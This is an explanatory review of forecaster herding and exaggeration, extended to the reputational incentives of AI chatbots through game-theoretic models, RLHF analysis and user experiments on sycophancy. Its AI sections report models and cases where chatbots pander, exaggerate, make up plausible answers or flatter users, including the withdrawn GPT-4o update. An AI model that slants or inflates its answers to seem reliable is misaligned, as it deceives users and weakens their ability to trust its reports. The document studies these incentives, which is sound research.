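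Outside events that change an advisor's circumstances give more convincing evidence than comparisons between advisors, because bold people may choose certain jobs. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts who follow a company for reasons largely unrelated to it. As that number grows, forecasts should bunch more tightly if analysts want to be near one another, and spread out if they want to stand out. The forecasts followed the first pattern. This doesn't strictly contradict Bernhardt and colleagues, because analysts could exaggerate on average but exaggerate less when more of them follow the same company.

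*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* tests for herding with randomised trials on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. For some companies, the site hid other people's forecasts until users had entered their own. Users who saw more of others' forecasts gave less weight to their own information. This made individual forecasts more accurate but the average forecast less accurate, because less private information went into it. The trials don't isolate the effect of reputation, since users had good reason to learn from others whether or not anyone judged them. But they show that a client who plans to average many opinions should want advisors not to follow one another, even when following would make each advisor more accurate.

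### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement is about advisors in different positions. On the whole, newcomers stay closer to the consensus than veterans do. This supports Avery and Chevalier, who expected people to become bolder as they learn how good they are, over Prendergast and Stole, who expected the young to be impetuous. Chevalier and Ellison suggest this is because young fund managers probably don't yet know their own ability, so they have no private confidence to display. Graham's newsletters fit this pattern less well, though a high reputation isn't the same as long experience.

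Rewards also differ, since the risk of losing a job discourages boldness while publicity and tournaments encourage it, and the same analyst may face all three. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found exaggeration in most industrial economies but herding in emerging ones. They attribute the difference to the frequency of crises in emerging economies, because forecasters generally herded when uncertainty was high. This is consistent with the idea that forecasters stay close to the consensus when they are more likely to be badly wrong, but they may also learn more from one another at such times.

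Whether a record shows herding can depend as much on the test as on the advisors. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt ran several tests on one set of forecasts for nine currencies against the dollar, up to the end of 2024, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. One test checks whether forecasters revise their forecasts towards the consensus. The results pointed to herding in 86 per cent of cases when the test used the current month's consensus, but showed a significant effect in only 44 per cent when it used the previous month's. News explains much of the difference. If the dollar falls sharply, forecasters all revise in the same direction that month, which looks like herding even if nobody copied anyone else.

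When Allayioti and Garratt compared forecasts with outcomes instead, they found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51 per cent of cases. The remaining cases pointed to exaggeration more often than to herding. Overreaction also varied with how far ahead people were forecasting. Forecast revisions were significantly related to later errors for only one of the nine currencies at one month ahead, but for five at three months and all nine at six months, mostly because forecasters had overreacted. A study of one-month forecasts could therefore miss marked overreaction in the same people's six-month forecasts.

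Random error can make one test find herding and another find exaggeration in the same forecasts. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the consensus of 3 per cent, but mistakenly reports 3.4 in January and then reports 3 in February. A test based on revisions would classify her move towards the consensus as herding, while a test based on outcomes would classify the 3.4 as exaggeration because it was probably too high. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) found contradictory results of this kind in forecasts of inflation and output growth, and showed that a model with individual quirks and reporting errors could explain them without any imitation. Allayioti and Garratt similarly find that differing opinions and noise explain most of the disagreement between currency forecasters, and that a wide range of measures of uncertainty explain little of the apparent herding or exaggeration.

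The evidence against widespread herding is therefore stronger than the evidence for deliberate exaggeration. Noise makes forecasts overshoot, so an advisor who overshoots may just be careless, while one who still undershoots is probably leaning towards the consensus.

### Errors that make a test mislead

- Using a consensus that the advisor could not see. Suppose ten economists have equally good, independent evidence and no other information, and each reports honestly without seeing the others' forecasts. Compared with the average of the other nine, each would overshoot about 90 per cent of the time and have a slope of 0.1. They have exaggerated nothing. They just couldn't use information they didn't have. The right comparison is with the latest consensus available before the advisor spoke, and it must leave out the advisor's own forecast.

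- Treating noise as strategy. If forecasters all share the honest consensus view and each adds a random error half as large as the uncertainty about the outcome, they overshoot 65 per cent of the time. Noise doesn't explain why overshooting should rise when a ranking is about to close or fall when forecasts are anonymous, so the comparison of stakes in step 3 is essential.

- Confusing the pull of the consensus with the pull of the advisor's own past. Ichiue, Nakazono and Shigemi (2012) found that Japanese forecasters seemed to herd on share prices and to be bold on bond yields. The difference came at least partly from how they reacted to their own earlier forecasts, rather than to other people's.

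- Counting one surprise many times. If fifty analysts all forecast higher earnings than last year's and a recession proves them wrong, the record contains something closer to one observation than to fifty. When forecasts lie on both sides of the consensus, a common surprise largely cancels out, but when they nearly all lie on one side, it doesn't. The researcher then needs many separate events, whatever the number of advisors.

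- Pooling advisors who lean in opposite directions. If half the advisors overshoot 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, the group looks perfectly honest. Theory gives reasons to expect such mixtures. In a model by Zwiebel that Chevalier and Ellison describe, average managers choose the conventional course because it lowers their risk of dismissal, while both the best and the worst may prefer an unconventional one.

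- Reading the order of forecasts as imitation. Early forecasts tend to be more informative than late ones, and it's tempting to conclude that the latecomers are copying. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, show that this can happen without any copying. In their model a single analyst, who is either an expert or a quack, chooses when to make a prediction. An expert may learn the truth at any time, while a quack can only guess. Experts will speak as soon as they know something only if evaluators give more credit for early correct predictions, and evaluators will do that only if early predictions are more reliable.

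- Ignoring the advice that nobody gave. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, an analyst's reputation gradually improves while she stays silent, and drops when she makes a prediction, until the outcome shows whether she was right. Advisors who can choose when to speak may leave out the forecasts they are least sure of, so gaps in the record may not be random. The gaps can be large. In Allayioti and Garratt's data, the average forecaster of the pound contributed 133 monthly forecasts over a period of 358 months.

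- Ignoring the advisors who have left. Suppose half of all newcomers are bold, and that each year 20 per cent of bold advisors lose their jobs, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. After ten years only about 35 per cent of the survivors would be bold, even if nobody had changed their behaviour. This kind of attrition makes veterans look more conventional, so it can't explain why researchers have usually found them bolder. But it could hide a real increase in boldness, and only a record that follows the same people from the start of their careers can separate the two.

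## Working out the reputational incentives of an AI advisor

Hörner and Onuchic model two chatbots that compete for a rater's approval. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as its advertising. Neither model includes a reward for agreeing with the user, so any distortion comes from the wish to seem well informed. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the better-informed chatbot tells the truth. In Cheng and Reshidi's, a chatbot that is less reliable than advertised always distorts some of its answers, and the direction of the distortion depends on users' checking habits.

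### A rater chooses between two chatbots

Suppose a rater asks two chatbots a question whose answer is a percentage, and every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right. One chatbot has the correct answer from a source. The other has no information about the answer but can produce a plausible figure. At first, the rater thinks either chatbot is equally likely to be the informed one. She also has a clue of her own, a figure that may be off by up to 25 points in either direction. After seeing both answers, she must pick the chatbot she thinks is more likely to be informed, and a chatbot is rewarded only if she picks it.

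An answer is consistent if it could be true given the rater's clue, which here means it is within 25 points of the clue. With a clue of 60, any answer from 35 to 85 is consistent. The true answer is always consistent, so if the informed chatbot tells the truth and only one answer is consistent, the rater knows which chatbot to pick. If both answers are consistent, the clue fits them equally well, because errors of every size up to 25 points are equally likely. For example, a clue of 60 fits an answer of 40 as well as an answer of 58. The rater then faces a tie, as long as the uninformed chatbot is equally likely to give any figure.

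If she broke ties by tossing a coin, the uninformed chatbot would do best to answer 50 every time. An answer of 50 is consistent with any clue from 25 to 75, which she has half the time, while an answer of 100 is consistent only with a clue of at least 75, which she has a quarter of the time.

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Chance that it is consistent | Chance that the rater picks it if she tosses a coin in ties | How often she must pick it, when consistent, to make all answers pay equally |
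|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 75 | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% |

Hörner and Onuchic call this clustering in the middle "pandering." Such pure pandering couldn't last, because raters would learn to distrust an answer of 50, even when it was true.

Their solution is for the rater to favour the less expected answer in a tie. Under one rule that works, the rater picks whichever of the two consistent answers is further from 50 about half the time if that answer is very close to 50, 63 per cent of the time if it is 25 or 75, and 83 per cent if it is 0 or 100. Every answer then gives the uninformed chatbot the same 21 per cent chance, so it gains nothing by answering near the middle. In equilibrium it spreads its answers evenly over the scale, as the true answers are.

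The informed chatbot does better by telling the truth than by seeking this premium. If it knows that the answer is 50 and says so, the rater picks it 71 per cent of the time. If it says 75 instead, half of her possible clues rule that answer out, and its chance falls to 64 per cent even if she picks it whenever neither answer is consistent with her clue. A true answer is always consistent with her clue, and no premium in this rule is large enough to make up for losing that consistency.

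The rater picks the informed chatbot with probability 1 − ε/2 + ε²/6, where ε is the largest possible error in her clue, as a share of half the scale. Here ε is 25/50, or 0.5, so the probability is 79 per cent. In 58 per cent of cases only one answer is consistent with her clue, so she is certain. In the other 42 per cent she is right half the time. She would be right 89 per cent of the time overall if her clue could be off by at most 12.5 points, and 67 per cent if it could be off by up to 50. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure identifies the informed chatbot more often if she must pick one of the two.

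An "extreme" answer here is one that is unlikely to look plausible to the rater, whether or not it is radical. "No change" would be extreme if raters' clues seldom pointed to it.

The truthful outcome is also only one of several equilibria, although it is the best one for the rater. In another, both chatbots ignore the question and she picks at random. In a third, the informed chatbot reveals only whether the answer is above or below the middle. The rater also has no incentive of her own to follow the right rule for ties. She loses nothing today by tossing a coin, but if raters in general toss coins, the uninformed chatbot has a reason to pander again.

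When Hörner and Onuchic relax their assumptions, the informed chatbot stays honest but the uninformed one starts to pander. If the true answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, the uninformed chatbot stops giving the most unexpected answers. If the rater's clue has bell-shaped errors, it still uses every answer but gives middling ones too often. The proof also allows both chatbots to have imperfect evidence, provided that the weaker one's evidence is a blurred version of the stronger one's. It fails if each has separate evidence of its own. This is a serious limit because two companies' systems, trained on different data and connected to different tools, will often each have evidence that the other lacks.

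### Why an uninformed favourite plays safe

Suppose the rater initially gives one chatbot, the favourite, a 75 per cent chance of being the informed one. In Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium, an uninformed favourite stays between 33 and 67, the middle third of the scale, while an uninformed underdog uses the whole scale. With a clue this rough, the width of the favourite's range, as a fraction of the scale, is the underdog's initial chance divided by the favourite's, or 25/75.

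The rater already leans towards the favourite, so an uninformed favourite mainly needs to avoid answers that her clue rules out. It keeps to the middle of the scale, where her clue rules out answers least often, but this makes its middling answers less convincing. Because all its answers fall in the middle third of the scale, it is three times as likely as an informed favourite to give any particular answer there. This exactly cancels the favourite's three-to-one odds and leaves the rater with a tie. If an uninformed underdog also kept to the middle, its middling answers would become suspect too, and the rater would side with the favourite.

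When the rater has a sharper clue and a stronger initial view, she picks the favourite whenever its answer is consistent. This happens, for example, if her clue is never off by more than 12.5 points and she gives the favourite at least a two-thirds chance. An uninformed favourite's only incentive is then to give a plausible answer.

The model therefore predicts that when a well-regarded AI system makes something up, it will stay closer to what users already find plausible than a system with a poor reputation would. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by changing the name or reputation shown beside the same system's answers.

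### A company whose model falls short of its advertising

Cheng and Reshidi consider a company with no competitors. It advertises how well its model does at, say, graduate mathematics, and a user asks the model about something else. She can't tell whether the model is as reliable on her topic as the advertising implies. The company knows the model is less reliable there, but would like her to think otherwise.

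The company chooses in advance, through training, a rule that turns the model's conclusion into an answer. The user knows the rule, but not whether her answer comes from this model or from one that is as good as advertised and reports its best estimate honestly. The company tries to maximise the expected logarithm of the odds she gives to having the better model. Cheng and Reshidi justify this objective by imagining a user who keeps asking questions until the accumulated evidence convinces her to leave.

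In the earlier growth forecast, the prior is 2 per cent, with a precision of 1, and the evidence points to 4 per cent. A model as good as advertised would put a weight of 0.8 on the evidence and answer 3.6. The actual model should put a weight of only 0.5 on it, so its honest answer is 3. Like the less able economist's forecasts, its honest answers stay closer to the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points compared with 0.89 for the better model.

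Suppose the company multiplies each departure from the prior by k, so that k = 1 is honest, and the user checks a share a of the answers against the truth. With these weights, Cheng and Reshidi's formula for the expected loss of reputation becomes

L = ½[0.625k² − 1 − ln(0.625k²)] + a[0.29 + 1.25(k − 1)²].

The first part measures how much the spread of the model's answers differs from that of the better model's answers, and 0.625 is 0.5/0.8. The 0.29 is the average loss from a check even when the model is honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth than the better model's would be. The last term is the extra loss from a check when the company has moved the answer away from the model's own conclusion.

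| How far the company stretches answers | Loss if the user never checks | Loss if she checks every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 1) | 0.048 | 0.339 |
| By 9% (k = 1.093) | 0.019 | 0.322 |
| By 26% (k = 1.265) | 0 | 0.380 |

If the user checks none of the answers, the company does best with k = √(0.8/0.5) = 1.265, which makes the model's answers exactly as spread out as the better model's. If the user checks all of them, the best k solves 1/k − 0.625k = 2.5(k − 1), which gives 1.093. If the user checks half, the best k is 1.14. When the model's own conclusion is that growth will be 3 per cent, it would forecast 3.26 per cent with no checks and 3.09 per cent if every answer is checked.

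Checking at a constant rate reduces exaggeration but can't eliminate it, because a small enough exaggeration always benefits the advisor. The penalty when the user checks grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from looking more like the better model is roughly proportional to it.

Cheng and Reshidi prove more generally that honest reporting is never optimal, however users vary their checks. For honesty to be best, the risk of a check would have to offset the gain from imitation at every possible answer, but that gain keeps growing as answers become bolder. In this example, a forecast of 5 per cent is 23 times as likely to come from the better model as from an honest version of the actual one, and the ratio is higher for bolder forecasts. The average loss from a check on an honest answer, however, never exceeds 0.29.

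### When users check what surprises them

A user may accept an answer that fits what she already thought and check one that doesn't. A weak model is then less likely to be exposed if it gives the answers users expect, so its company has a reason to favour those answers.

In Cheng and Reshidi's analysis, the company still starts from the better model's spread of answers, but it now gives less weight to answers that users are more likely to check. In the growth example, an answer that users always check gets 0.75 times the weight of one they never check (e^−0.29). This tilts the target towards the prior. If the tilt is strong enough, some of the model's answers become sycophantic.

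With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, guaranteeing this takes a large difference in checking rates. If users check nearly every surprising answer, and the rate rises steeply as soon as an answer departs from what they expected, the condition holds when they check fewer than about 19 per cent of the answers they fully expected. The condition is much easier to meet if the company advertises a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.8. The average loss from a check then rises from 0.29 to 3.35, because a nearly perfect model's answers would almost exactly match the truth, and a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two checking rates is enough.

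Cheng and Reshidi illustrate the effect with an advertised weight of 0.97 and an actual weight of 0.3. If users check a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the model exaggerates every conclusion by 19 per cent. If they never check a fully expected answer, and the rate rises to a quarter as answers become more surprising, the model shifts about 85 per cent of its conclusions towards the user's view and exaggerates only the rest, which are the most surprising. Users check less in the second case, but less checking alone would have produced more exaggeration, so the sycophancy comes from checking surprising answers more often than expected ones.

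The theory also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. It fades where the model is nearly as good as advertised, because checking its answers then reveals little. It also fades where the model knows almost nothing. Its honest conclusions there would all be so close to users' own views that they would reveal how little it knows, so the company has to spread them further from those views.

It isn't obvious that users should check surprising answers more often. If models are honest, a surprising answer is more likely to come from the better model, so it leaves the user with less uncertainty. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense only if more depends on them. For example, an employee might do so because her boss will blame her for a mistake only if the AI's answer led her to depart from normal practice.

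### Where the two models differ

The two results are more similar than they appear. If a system has no information about a figure between 0 and 100, its honest best estimate is 50. Hörner and Onuchic's uninformed chatbot instead spreads its answers over the whole scale. They describe this as an absence of pandering, but it is also exaggeration, because the chatbot has no evidence for moving away from 50. The worse system in Cheng and Reshidi's model also exaggerates when nobody checks its answers. In both models, the worse system matches the spread of the better one's answers.

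Both models also pull answers back towards the middle, because unexpected answers are more likely to be exposed than expected ones. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the rater's clue exposes them, since it rules out 100 more often than 50. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the user's extra checks do. The rater's premium for unexpected answers cancels the pull in Hörner and Onuchic's model, but Cheng and Reshidi's user offers no such premium.

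She has no occasion to offer one, because the company's reward is esteem, which depends directly on what she believes about the model. Hörner and Onuchic's chatbots are rewarded through selection, which depends on a choice the rater makes. Under esteem, two equally credible answers must earn the same reward, as if the rater broke ties by tossing a coin. Under selection, she can treat equally credible answers differently without ever rewarding one she thinks less likely to be right. Hörner and Onuchic conclude that this freedom can restore honesty, which Ottaviani and Sørensen found generally fails when experts seek esteem.

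The two papers also treat good systems differently. Hörner and Onuchic prove that their informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. Cheng and Reshidi assume that a model as good as advertised would be honest, and that the weaker model imitates it. Their result covers only models that fall short, so it leaves open whether a company with an excellent model would also want to slant its answers.

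### Training, leaderboards and subscriptions

Chatbot training mixes selection with esteem. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers use raters' choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score, and the chatbot learns from the scores. The raters select answers, but the chatbot earns something more like esteem. It could get extra reward for unexpected answers only if raters favored them for being unexpected and the reward model learned that preference. Raters may well penalize unexpected answers instead, given their recorded preference for agreement. The textbook adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

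Some newer methods are closer to a coin toss, and others to selection. The reward model in *IRPM* (2026) scores each answer separately, and gave two competing answers the same score 8.2 per cent of the time on average. Tied answers get equal rewards, as in a coin toss. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses an AI judge that must choose one of two answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method records a tie only if the two verdicts conflict. This is closer to selection, but forcing a choice helps only if the judge leans the right way when it is unsure.

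Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena look most like Hörner and Onuchic's set-up. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a draw, so neither model starts as the favourite, at least if voters can't recognise its style. But the scoring of draws is closer to the coin toss than to the rule that sustains honesty, because none of three common treatments gives extra credit for the less expected answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, report that 30 to 40 per cent of votes in three such datasets are draws, and that the usual rating systems move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) considers the other two treatments, dropping draws and counting them as half a vote for each side.

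However, many draws aren't ties in Hörner and Onuchic's sense. Tang and colleagues found that draws are about 37 per cent more likely on very easy questions and 35 per cent more likely on highly objective ones, where both models may have given the same correct answer. Ties matter for honesty only when the two answers conflict and the voter can't tell which is right. The share of draws doesn't show how common such ties are, or which answers voters favour when they choose a winner anyway.

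Subscriptions fit Cheng and Reshidi's model better. The user knows which company's AI she is using, has seen its advertising, and decides over many questions whether to keep paying. The company can't consider every answer individually, but it can set the AI's general habits in training. The model's weakest assumption is that the user knows those habits. Few subscribers could say how widely an AI's answers are spread, although a long-term subscriber might develop a sense of it.

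The direction of the distortion depends on how people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check at least some of the time. The chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) often described checking as a standing habit, and 68 per cent said they always verify factual content. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that checking depends mainly on who the user is, and that people who trust a chatbot more check it less. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 per cent of respondents said high stakes prompt them to double-check, but respondents were on average neutral on whether they check only what seems obviously false.

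Taken at face value, these habits look more like checking at a constant rate, which would lead to exaggeration. But none of the four measures how much more often the same person checks an answer that contradicts her. A gap of 10 percentage points could be enough to produce sycophancy when a company advertises near-perfect reliability, and a survey about general habits could easily miss it. Sycophancy may also have a simpler cause, which is that companies supply as much of it as users like. This would fit with the evidence so far, as *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) finds that users show no demand for more than a standard model already provides.

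Advice on how much work to delegate to AI is hard to check against the truth, so it is close to Cheng and Reshidi's case without checks. In that case, their model predicts exaggeration in whichever direction the evidence points. Suppose a firm expects to hand over 20 per cent of its decisions. With the weights used above, an AI whose best estimate of the right figure was 30 per cent would recommend 33 per cent, and one whose best estimate was 10 per cent would recommend 7 per cent. The reputational motive makes the advice more extreme in both cases, without favouring delegation or restraint.

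### Does a trained model behave like a player in equilibrium?

Both models predict what the parties would do if each responded optimally to the others. A trained language model need not behave this way. No one trains it to invent answers in the optimal proportions, and few raters know the tie-breaking rule that is meant to make it answer honestly.

The objection is weaker against Cheng and Reshidi, because there the company chooses the strategy. The company might get close to the best rule by trial and error, keeping whichever version of the model loses the fewest subscribers. This could work even if the company didn't understand why that version does well and the model had no goals.

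A similar argument applies to training on raters' choices, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the idealised result of such training, in which the new chance of each possible answer is proportional to the old one multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers train. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time before training, and βr is higher by 1 for endorsing the belief than for correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, so the model endorses the belief 54 per cent of the time, without any strategic reasoning.

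This account explains which way a model moves, but not why it would stop at an equilibrium. It also offers a rival explanation for differences between topics. Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence that models adopt a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training has little effect on a model whose answer is already nearly certain. The same reward that raises endorsement from 30 to 54 per cent would raise it from 1 per cent to less than 3. Models may therefore adopt fewer wrong answers in elementary mathematics simply because they are already accurate at it.

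*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a simple program that learns to advise by trying out messages and repeating those that have worked well, while the client responds rationally to its current habits. When the program and the client have the same interests, the program learns to communicate well even if its first messages mean nothing. In the main example, any stable outcome provides at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit. When the program gains by pushing the client's decision upwards, its behaviour never settles down. It inflates its reports, the client discounts them, and it inflates them again. In simulations, both sides still do better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory. The program is rewarded for influence rather than reputation, and is far simpler than a language model, but the result shows that equilibrium analysis can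 underestimate how well both sides do when the advisor learns.

Hörner and Onuchic's chatbots might not settle on fixed strategies either. Once the informed chatbot is truthful, the rater and the uninformed chatbot have exactly opposed interests, because she makes a mistake whenever she picks the uninformed one. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of learning rules cycles in two-player games with opposed interests, if both players mix all their options in equilibrium. The uninformed chatbot might give middling answers until raters grew suspicious of them, then bolder answers until raters grew suspicious of those, and then return to middling ones. If the game stayed the same, average behavior over time would still match the equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that the average may not match it when the game keeps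 changing, as it does when developers replace models and raters. A developer could therefore find that one version of a chatbot panders and the next exaggerates, without having changed how raters reward it.

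## What users, raters and benchmarks reward in AI advice

In the models of Hörner and Onuchic and of Cheng and Reshidi, chatbots gain only by seeming well informed. Real users may also enjoy agreement for its own sake, and raters and benchmarks have their own criteria. Researchers have measured many of these incentives directly, by varying how an AI system answers or by studying which answers people choose.

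### Do users want more agreement?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is the broadest test so far. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after about three minutes with a standard chatbot, and some after talking to a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

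Even the standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. Yet the standard chatbot drew people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that the two groups would end up further apart, as they would if people took such advice at face value. The standard chatbot also made answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version left the gap between the groups roughly unchanged.

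Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to be sycophantic and discount its advice accordingly, so only unexpected sycophancy distorts their decisions. As this explanation implies, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less. This gives some support to Cheng and Reshidi's assumption that users know a chatbot's habits, though frequent users may also differ from others in other ways.

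After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again, knowing that their choice might count. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of 65 per cent, though this difference is only marginally significant. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising that share by over 5 percentage points.

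Companies don't seem to be competing to flatter users more, either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's standard chatbot. Average sycophancy had shown no clear trend since 2024.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, seem to find the opposite. They ran two experiments on personal disputes with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a dispute in which an online crowd had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and answered as if they were the writer. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, some participants got an AI that endorsed the user's behaviour and others got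 one that didn't. Those who got the endorsing AI rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than the others were. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends.

In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, with one that endorsed them less. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the commercial level of agreement with higher levels. Users may therefore prefer the usual amount of agreement to less, without wanting more. The topics also differed, and hearing that you have wronged a friend is probably more painful than hearing a reason to save more. Neither study followed people for months, which a company would need to do to learn how agreement affects subscription cancellations.

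Agreement is also hard to separate from the other things people like about AI advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with an AI advisor and some with another participant. Participants rated the AI advisors as much more trustworthy than the human ones and also as more sycophantic. But the AI advisors wrote eight times as many words and offered more facts, so people may not have trusted them because they agreed. Donations were about the same with either kind of advisor, or with none.

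The AI's advice in this experiment moved towards the users. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as human advisors did.

People may care more about whether an advisor shares their values than whether it shares their conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas. Participants most often chose the advisor that argued from their values but recommended the opposite option (40 per cent of choices). However, the study inferred each person's preferred option from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" option. When participants considered using the advisors for new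 tasks, they shifted towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. The share choosing no advisor rose as the AI's role grew, from 12 per cent when they would only consult it to 38 per cent when it would act for them.

Users, then, reward a moderate amount of agreement. The evidence is fairly good for single conversations and weak for long relationships.

### Do users accept an advisor that stays silent?

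An AI system can also protect its record by declining to advise when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how users respond to this. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing the AI's advice and then deciding whether to switch. One group always received advice. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but they randomly chose when to withhold it. On the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice to switch.

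| How participants saw their own financial expertise | Followed the advice of an AI that always advised | Followed the advice of an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30 per cent of the scale) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstaining on the AI's influence differed significantly between confident and less confident participants, although the fall among the less confident could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among confident people to reduced effort, because weighing every recommendation against their own judgement tires them. About a quarter of the participants were in the confident group, so the rise and the fall nearly cancel out across the sample. A company whose customers resembled these participants would gain little influence on average by teaching its AI to abstain, but one that served professionals might gain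 a good deal.

Participants never learned whether any advice was right, so the experiment measures only how appealing people find an advisor that claims to be selective. In practice, abstaining should also prevent some bad advice, and users who saw how the advice turned out might come to value that.

The evidence that users reward confident advice over hedged advice is much weaker than the evidence that they reward agreement. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which users found safety refusals frustrating, and one in which people were less likely to rely too much on an AI that expressed doubt in the first person. Neither finding shows whether people would choose a confident advisor over one that hedges.

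### What training data reward

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three collections of human choices between AI answers. They used an AI grader to judge whether the user had made a valid claim and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows how the answer that people preferred compared with the alternative:

| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
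|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is harmless, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer still had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 3-point advantage in HH-RLHF, though it had a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Raters don't all favor flattery, so developers can change what training rewards by changing who rates the answers and what they ask the raters to do.

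Even a mild preference can have a large effect once developers train on it. Leaving ties aside, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers commonly use to turn choices into rewards, this is a reward advantage of ln(28.4/19.8), or 0.36. Suppose the same advantage applied to a false belief that a model endorses 30 per cent of the time before training. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, the model would endorse it 38 per cent of the time if the training pressure β were 1, and 72 per cent if β were 5. In their experiments, they found that rewards were often higher for agreeing with false beliefs, and that the size of this advantage predicted which way a model would drift.

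The rater may also be another AI system. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model endorsed users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result shows only that the problem can arise.

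There is less evidence on confidence and length. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on human feedback amplified overconfident language. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, notes that if rewards favour long and confident answers over accurate ones, training will push a model towards detailed fabrications. This follows from how training works, but it does not show how strongly raters prefer such answers.

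The best-known failure linked to user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

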